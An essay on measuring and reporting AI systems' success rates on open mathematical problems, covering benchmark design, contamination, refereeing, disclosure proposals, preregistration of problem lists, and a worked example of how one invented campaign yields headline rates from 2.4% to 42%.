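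The harness for FrontierMath Erdős may be less of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier test on other conjectures, in which neither the harness's extra features nor the offline papers changed accuracy compared with a basic agent. That test can't show how many of the 66 failures in Astra's benchmark run contained a correct argument that Astra had not managed to formalise. To find out, experts would have to read Astra's unfinished work, which is the kind of refereeing that the formal format otherwise makes unnecessary.

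Some useful mathematics gets no credit under these rules. If a model proved that one of the conjectures implies a famous open problem, mathematicians might accept that as the best available answer for now, but it would count as a failure on the test.

### One person's list

Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". He set no upper limit on difficulty, so the list may include conjectures that will stay open for a very long time regardless of progress in AI. A low score on the list is weak evidence of how AI would do on the other 584 or so open problems on his website, many of which have had far less attention.

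Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it would be surprising, but possible, for a single new insight to settle all seven. That would add ten percentage points to a model's score.

Three more of the 68 conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem about colouring the plane. When Bloom drew up the list, mathematicians knew that the smallest workable number of colours was five, six or seven, and each possible answer became a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is six would settle all three. The 68 conjectures are therefore not independent tests, so the intervals given earlier are somewhat too narrow as a guide to how a model would do on other problems.

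### Seventeen solutions by late October

The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's test lists 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's large release on 6 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so 25% is a combined score, and no single system has been shown to solve that many of the problems.

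The 17 new solutions are a reason not to read too much into Astra's failures. At least 12 of them are to problems that Astra never resolved in Epoch AI's attempts. Astra had completed fewer than two attempts at no more than seven of those 12, so at least five had remained unresolved after two or more attempts. These problems were solved within two months, whether by a stronger system, with a bigger budget or by a person.

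OpenAI's proof that five colours are not enough for the plane only partly answers the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, but it disproves, and so fully settles, one of the 68 conjectures, which says that the answer is exactly five. Whether a theorem counts as partial progress or a full resolution can therefore depend on how the problem is stated in the list being counted.

None of the models tested by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026. All the solutions appeared after that, so the models could not have learned them in training. Later models might. Epoch AI says it can then drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the remaining list harder. If all 17 solved problems were dropped, Astra's benchmark score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because both problems it solved would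 be among those removed.

### Problems that may have no solution

Some tests that use open problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula, instead of a proof. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems of this kind from working mathematicians. If the object does not exist, no answer can pass. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason.

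A perfect system might therefore score only 60%. A system that solved five of the 50 problems would have a success rate of 10% on the full list, but between 11% and 17% on the problems that have a solution. Nobody knows which problems are unsolvable, so they can't be removed in advance.

FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this by accepting disproofs. Astra's solution to problem 74 was a disproof, so it would have scored one out of 68 if only proofs had counted. A few conjectures could still be unsolvable if Lean's axioms are too weak to prove or disprove them.

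Some of the 101 problems in HorizonMath may have no solution, and its checks can accept wrong answers. For some problems, a system passes by giving a formula whose value matches a known number to many decimal places. The match is strong evidence that the formula is right, but not a proof, and HorizonMath describes such answers as conjectures until someone proves them. An AI judge also has to reject answers that merely write out the digits. Accepting wrong answers would raise the reported success rate, while including unsolvable problems would lower it.

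### Problems that are easier, misstated or no longer open

OEIS Open uses the 492 conjectures about integer sequences that Tsoukalas and colleagues had tried, and it requires formal proofs. Because it is larger, its margins of error are much narrower than those of a test with 68 conjectures. But Adamczewski and Bloom say the mathematical significance of these conjectures is uncertain, so a 9% success rate on this list could be less impressive than 3% on Bloom's list.

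The h1 agent tried 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures, the public repository of Lean statements, and settled eight, or 3.4%. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resolved none of Bloom's 68. Chance could explain the difference, since a model with a 3.4% success rate would fail on all 68 about one time in ten. The targets also differ in difficulty, even when they share a problem number. Problem 138 concerns how far one must count before every colouring of the numbers in two colours contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour. *h1* reports a proof that this count grows faster than 2ᵏ. The problem on Bloom's list is to prove that it grows faster than *c*ᵏ for every fixed *c*, a much stronger statement.

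The agent also found short disproofs of several statements that had been formalized incorrectly. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the 2000s but whose Lean version lacked a necessary condition. The disproof was valid for the faulty statement, so a count based only on what Lean accepts would include it as a success.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines whether problems marked as open really are. It collects 12,151 records of research problems from 62 sources, mostly in mathematics. About half are labeled "open", which only repeats what the source claimed on a certain date, and another 46% have no assessed status. Some problems appear more than once. Dividing a model's successes on the whole collection by 12,151 would therefore give a success rate with little meaning.

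The problems in a smaller benchmark were checked more carefully. A review of an early version found that four of what were apparently 30 open problems had been solved during 2026, including whether the sum of 1/*n*⁵ over all positive whole numbers is irrational. The review also removed two problems from the solved group, one because the literature already contained an older answer and the other because its supposed solution was wrong.

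Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved problems and ten open ones. They allowed three hours per problem and required formal proofs. Without access to outside sources, each agent solved between zero and seven of the 40. With live web access, the best agent solved 27. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with web access, the agent had fetched a published solution, so nearly all of the improvement came from finding existing solutions. A few runs with web access also produced accepted proofs of a problem labelled open, but only with the help of a published solution, which suggests that the label was already out of date.

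Excluding problems because of possible contamination can raise a success rate as well as lower it. GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven of the 40 problems, or 18%, without outside sources. Yao and colleagues also calculated its score after excluding problems that OpenAI's own models had solved or whose solutions predated the model's training cutoff. Its success rate rose to 27%, or four of 15, because it had failed to solve 22 of the 25 excluded problems.

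Many of the failures were also short. When the agents could stop at any time, Claude Sonnet 5.5's attempts without outside sources typically lasted about 20 seconds, and it solved nothing. When the harness repeatedly prompted it to continue, it solved four problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven instead of two. An early stop and a three-hour search each count as one failed attempt, although they give very different evidence about what the model can do. In the benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, every failed attempt continued until its budget ran out.

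## What a report of attempts and verification should contain

To interpret a count of failures, a reader also needs some account of what the system did in each attempt. Several groups of mathematicians asked for such accounts in 2026, but none asked for everything needed for a success rate.

### What mathematicians asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) asks mathematicians to add a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section to their papers, but leaves the section's exact contents open. It also objects to announcements in press releases and blog posts that omit the information other researchers need to evaluate a result. The declaration grew out of a 2025 conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

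Readers can learn a lot from a disclosure section about how a published theorem came about. These sections will rarely cover failures, because a mathematician who gets nothing useful from a model usually has no paper in which to report it.

In *A Modest Proposal*, written after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Peter Woit of Columbia University called for the company to document the agents, training data and prompts it had used, along with the dates of the prompts. He wanted to settle questions of priority. He also thought that a result from the prompt "solve problem X" could deserve different treatment from one that needed human insight.

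The most detailed requests came from AGMAI, the advisory group that asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Its nine members take no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions. Two of them, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, had examined the unit distance disproof.

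OpenAI announced in September that it had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it did not release the proofs at the time. AGMAI then surveyed mathematicians about what the company should do and received over 600 replies. On 29 September, it recommended that laboratories publish, for each result, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommended that a laboratory releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and report how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve.

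OpenAI said it drew on these recommendations for its release a week later, on 6 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, and Leech and colleagues describe what the company published.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | No name; it is the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
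| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Formal proofs for some results, with more to follow |
| How the laboratory chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The total number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
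| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it looks for alternatives |

Reporting the total of 4,000 was a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier announcements. It only partly meets AGMAI's request about failures, because readers can't tell whether the unsolved problems were about as hard as the solved ones or much harder.

AGMAI's list also has gaps. It omits the number of attempts at each problem, and its requests for prompts, costs and failures apply only to papers that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks only that she follow the usual norms, such as posting a preprint and submitting it to a journal. A laboratory could therefore avoid the request to count failures by having its own mathematicians study the best results. The proofs would be more valuable for being understood,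 but readers still would not know how often the model produces one.

Some mathematicians think better disclosure would not address the main problem. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's request not to test advanced problems on internal models, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. On the narrower question of success rates, public access to the model would help more than disclosure, because outsiders could run it on their own lists of problems and count the failures.

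First Proof's organisers could require disclosure in June because they ran the systems. Every system had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens, and its developers had to let the organisers publish the outputs, logs and code. *First Proof Second Batch* could only request disclosure for an informal experiment that began on 17 June, in which anyone could try a few separate problems. It asked participants for a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI, including all human involvement, and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens.

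### A minimal report

The table below lists the minimum a team would have to publish for readers to calculate and interpret a success rate. The example is an invented campaign on 500 open problems. The system produces candidate proofs for 150 of them, and the team finds referees for 60 of these proofs. The referees judge 25 correct. Ten of the 25 problems turn out to have published solutions already, and the system solved three others only after a substantial hint.

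| Item | Entry for the invented campaign | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem list, fixed and dated beforehand | 500 problems, lodged with an outside archive on 1 March | Leaving out problems after the system fails on them |
| Selection rule | All problems marked open in two fields on a public website | Taking success on easy problems as typical |
| Attempts per problem | Four, so 2,000 in total | Mistaking the best of four for a single attempt |
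| Stopping rule | Each attempt ends with a proof or after $60; the campaign ends after all 2,000 | Stopping when the results look good |
| Total cost | $100,000, including failures | Pricing only the successful attempts |
| Prompts and human interventions | One standard prompt; hints on 20 problems after the first attempt failed | Crediting the system with a person's idea |
| Filter | An AI grader kept at most one proof per problem, 150 in all | Taking the surviving proofs as typical output |
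| Refereeing | 60 proofs, each read by two outside specialists; the team chose which 60 | Assuming that the other 90 are equally good |
| Verdicts by category | 25 correct, 35 wrong, 90 not refereed | Counting unread proofs as successes, or forgetting them |
| Literature search | Published solutions found for ten of the 25 | Counting old results as new |
| Later corrections | A dated log, starting with none | Repeating a figure that is out of date |

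Most of these entries are a single number or sentence. The full report also needs a file with one row per problem, so a reader who disagrees with a classification can change it and recalculate the rates.

### Whether fixing the list in advance makes a difference

Medicine provides some evidence on the effect of registering plans beforehand. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did.

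Around 2000, researchers began registering such trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and stating there which outcome they would treat as the main one. Before that, a team could measure several outcomes and present the most favourable as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so the success rate might have stayed close to its earlier level if investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

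However, comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of registration. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the decades, which may have left less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin did check two other explanations, and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results.

Psychology has a stricter form of registration, the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect the data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

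If the hypotheses in the two groups had been equally good, the odds of a positive result would have been about 31 times too high in the ordinary papers. Andrews and Kasy used a different method and estimated a similar ratio, more than 30, for experimental economics and psychology. But the hypotheses probably weren't equally good. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose to repeat a study because they doubt it. Half of the registered reports that tested something new were positive, which is still far below 96%.

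These figures can't predict how much registration would lower the success rates that AI companies report. Some of the false positives in medicine and psychology came from flexible analysis, and the nearest equivalent in mathematics is flexibility about what counts as a solution. If a team states in advance that it will count only full solutions, it cannot later add special cases to its total. Special cases made up more than a quarter of OpenAI's October results.

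Registration also wouldn't force anyone to report a failure, but an unreported attempt would still have a public entry, so readers would know that a result was missing.

### Gaming the list

A company could cheat by testing its system on the problems before it registers them. Suppose it quietly runs the system on 1,000 problems and solves 50. It then registers a list of 100 that includes those 50, runs the system again, and reports a success rate of about 50% when the true rate is 5%.

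An outsider can prevent this by choosing the problems after the company has fixed its model and budget. If the outsider draws 100 of the 1,000 at random, the system will solve about five, however much secret testing the company has done. This works only if the company doesn't give the system solutions saved from earlier tests, so the outsider should also run the system, as First Proof does.

The company could also pick an easy list, so a written standard for including problems helps. The editorial board of the FrontierMath: Open Problems benchmark sorts its problems into four tiers by importance. According to Epoch AI, even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Success rates for each tier would be much easier to compare than one rate for a mixed list, although importance is not the same as difficulty. These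 rates would also partly answer AGMAI's question about failures on comparable problems.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a list private during a campaign. A mere rumour led OpenAI to try the Millennium Prize problems, so a published list could easily start a race. A team can avoid this by instead lodging a *cryptographic hash* of the list, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Nobody can work out the problems from the code, provided the file also contains random text to prevent guessing. When the team publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the list is unchanged.

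The archive would have to show how many lists each team had submitted. Otherwise a company could submit ten lists and reveal only the one where its system did best.

### Attempts, costs and the burden of logging

The invented team made four attempts at each problem but kept at most one proof. The 25 problems with a correct proof therefore account for between 25 and 100 successful attempts, or 1.25% to 5% of all 2,000 attempts, before counting any successes among the unrefereed problems. Someone who can make only one attempt per problem would want to know which end of that range the true figure is closer to. The team could find out by having referees read a random sample of the proofs that the grader discarded.

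The campaign cost $100,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 12 new solutions the system found without a hint. If the team counted only what it spent on the successful attempts, it would report about $50 per solution. Refereeing adds to the cost. If specialists spent three days on each of the 60 proofs, that is 180 days, or 15 for each of the 12 solutions, and their time may well be worth more than the computing.

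An average can also hide results that took far more computing than the rest. Constantin reports that two of OpenAI's October results did not follow the company's standard procedure. One of them greatly narrowed the region where zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Leech and colleagues infer from the change in procedure that this result needed far more than the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The average would badly mislead a mathematician planning to spend three hours of computing on a problem of similar importance. Publishing the amount of computing used in every attempt, or at least the median and the largest amounts, would avoid this.

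A harness can keep such records mostly automatically, since it already sends every prompt and receives every reply, and three university teams met First Proof's logging rule. Record-keeping is harder for a mathematician who chats with a model over several weeks, because she may use several accounts, think about the problem between sessions and forget where each idea came from.

An individual mathematician shouldn't be expected to provide the same report as a company that runs thousands of attempts. A short note with the model, the dates, the number of serious attempts and a link to the transcript would cover most of what readers need, and it would fit in the disclosure section that Alper and colleagues propose. She should also state whether she had tried the model on other problems first. Even a rough answer such as "about 20 others, without success" would be far more informative than leaving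 this out.

Refereeing is the larger burden, and it falls mostly on people who did not run the system. Tao (2026) notes that the Erdős problems website already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check the argument. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs themselves. It is fair to expect a company that produces proofs in bulk to pay for some of the checking, and AGMAI asks laboratories to fund the work of understanding their results.

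### Prompts, hints and trade secrets

The hypothetical team first ran the system on all 500 problems without hints, so 500 is a fair denominator for the system's autonomous success rate. If the team had given hints on 20 problems from the start, nobody would know whether the system could have solved them alone, and the team would have to calculate the rate from the other 480.

Most of the entries in a minimal report reveal no trade secrets. A rival learns very little about how to build a model from knowing that the model made four attempts at each of 500 problems and that referees accepted 25 proofs. Companies may object that prompts and harnesses are trade secrets, and some of them probably are, since a good harness can take months to build and a competitor could copy it in a day.

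A company can disclose a lot about its attempts and still protect its model. In the June round of First Proof, OpenAI agreed to let the organisers publish the outputs and logs of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without having to reveal the model's weights or training methods. A company can report costs using the public price of a comparable service, as OpenAI did when it gave its October figure in hours of ChatGPT Pro.

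If a prompt really is sensitive, an outside mathematician could read it under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it contained a mathematical idea. Readers would have to trust her judgement, which is less satisfactory than reading the prompt themselves. But it would be better than having neither the prompt nor an independent description of it, as is now the case for most of OpenAI's October results.

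Woit asked for the training data as well as the prompts, because the priority dispute over Navier–Stokes depends partly on what the model learned in training. Companies are least likely to grant this request, and calculating a success rate doesn't require the training data. The literature search and the use of unpublished problems can give a partial answer to whether the system can produce new mathematics.

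### Referees, verdicts and formal proof

The invented team chose which 60 proofs to send to referees, so the other 90 could all be wrong or all be right. Between 25 and 115 of the 500 problems (5% to 23%) therefore have a correct proof.

If the team had instead drawn the 60 at random from the 150, the same 25 correct verdicts would support a much narrower range, with no extra work for the referees. With 95% confidence, about 48 to 78 of the 150 proofs would be correct, which is roughly 10% to 16% of the 500 problems. A team that can't have every proof refereed should therefore choose at random which ones referees see first, and then send out any others that it particularly wants to publish.

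The verdicts also need a fixed unit of counting. The earlier estimate of about 156 formal proofs in OpenAI's October release came from taking 42% of the 372 results. But according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said it had formalised 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, which is also about 42%. The number of formal proofs may therefore be nearly twice that estimate, and the lower bound of 0.5% for the model's success rate may be too low. A file with one row per problem would have prevented this confusion.

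Formal proof would make some of this disclosure unnecessary, because a program can check the result without anyone having to trust the company. If the invented team's system had to write every candidate proof in Lean, every proof would get a verdict, and the team could report a single number instead of the range from 5% to 23%. That number could be too low, because some translations into Lean might fail.

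Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not how often the AI succeeds. It would accept the ten proofs of results already in print and the three that needed a hint along with the other 12, and the 25 Lean files would not show how many problems the team had tried.

Formal proofs can also mislead if the formal statement does not match the original problem, as Alper and colleagues warn. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice" and that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries.

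### The headlines one campaign can support

The invented team could truthfully announce any of the following.

| Headline | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "AI finds correct proofs in 42% of refereed cases" | 25 of 60 | 42% |
| "AI offers proofs for 30% of open problems" | 150 of 500 | 30% |
| "AI may have proved up to 23% of open problems" | 115 of 500 | 23% |
| "Experts confirm AI proofs for 5% of problems listed as open" | 25 of 500 | 5% |
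| "AI helps to solve 3% of problems for the first time" | 15 of 500 | 3% |
| "AI alone gives confirmed new solutions to 2.4% of problems" | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest, although all six describe the same campaign. Each figure has a use. The 42% matters to a journal editor deciding whether to send such proofs to referees, if future submissions go through the same selection. The 5% is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a correct argument and doesn't mind if it is already in print. The 2.4% is the right starting point for estimating how often the system adds something new to mathematics by itself.

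Even that figure is a lower bound, because some of the 90 unrefereed proofs may also be new, correct and autonomous. If all of them are, the total rises from 12 to 102, or 20.4%. If the share is no higher than among the refereed proofs, the total is at most about 30, or 6%. A careful headline would be "AI alone solves at least 2.4% of 500 open problems, with 90 proofs still unchecked".

The team also needs to take care with the order in which it removes successes. Suppose that two of the ten problems with published solutions had also needed a hint. Someone who subtracted ten for the literature and five for all hints would subtract those two twice and get ten new autonomous solutions instead of twelve. The invented report's wording avoids this error because it describes the three hinted solutions as "others", separate from the ten.

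### Corrections after publication

The count of 12 new autonomous solutions could fall as more people read the proofs. Suppose one reader finds one of the solutions in an old journal and another finds a fatal error in a second. The count would then fall to ten, or 2.0%, and the number of correct proofs would fall to 24, or 4.8%. The team should replace the old figures in its report with the corrected ones and give the date and reason for each change.

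OpenAI adopted part of this practice in October. Constantin reports that the company promised to fix errors quickly and to keep every earlier version of its papers public. AGMAI also wants a repository outside the laboratories' control that gives each paper a permanent identifier and records every change, because a company might lose interest in maintaining the record once the publicity is over.

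A correction log should also show which results depend on others. OpenAI's release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one by 10 October. An error in either could remove two solutions from the total, that result and the proof that depends on it.

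### People who keep no records

A report can give a success rate as long as the successes and failures come from the same group of attempts. The invented team can calculate its rate from its own 500 problems, even though nobody can count the failures of everyone who uses these models.

Mixing the groups would distort the success rate. Suppose a hobbyist uses the same system to solve a listed problem that the campaign had failed to solve. The website that lists the problems should mark this one as solved, but the team's count should stay at 12, because the hobbyist's attempts were not among the 2,000. If the team added outsiders' successes but not their failures, its rate would rise as more people used the system, even if the system never improved.

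To learn how often ordinary users succeed, researchers could recruit a sample of mathematicians before they start and follow all of them, including those who give up. They would need to ask about failures regularly, since people forget failed attempts much sooner than successes. AI companies could also search their records for attempts at well-known problems and publish only the totals. That would cover far more people, but many mathematicians put unpublished ideas into their prompts and would object to a company searching them. Following recruited mathematicians would take longer, but they would have agreed to take part.
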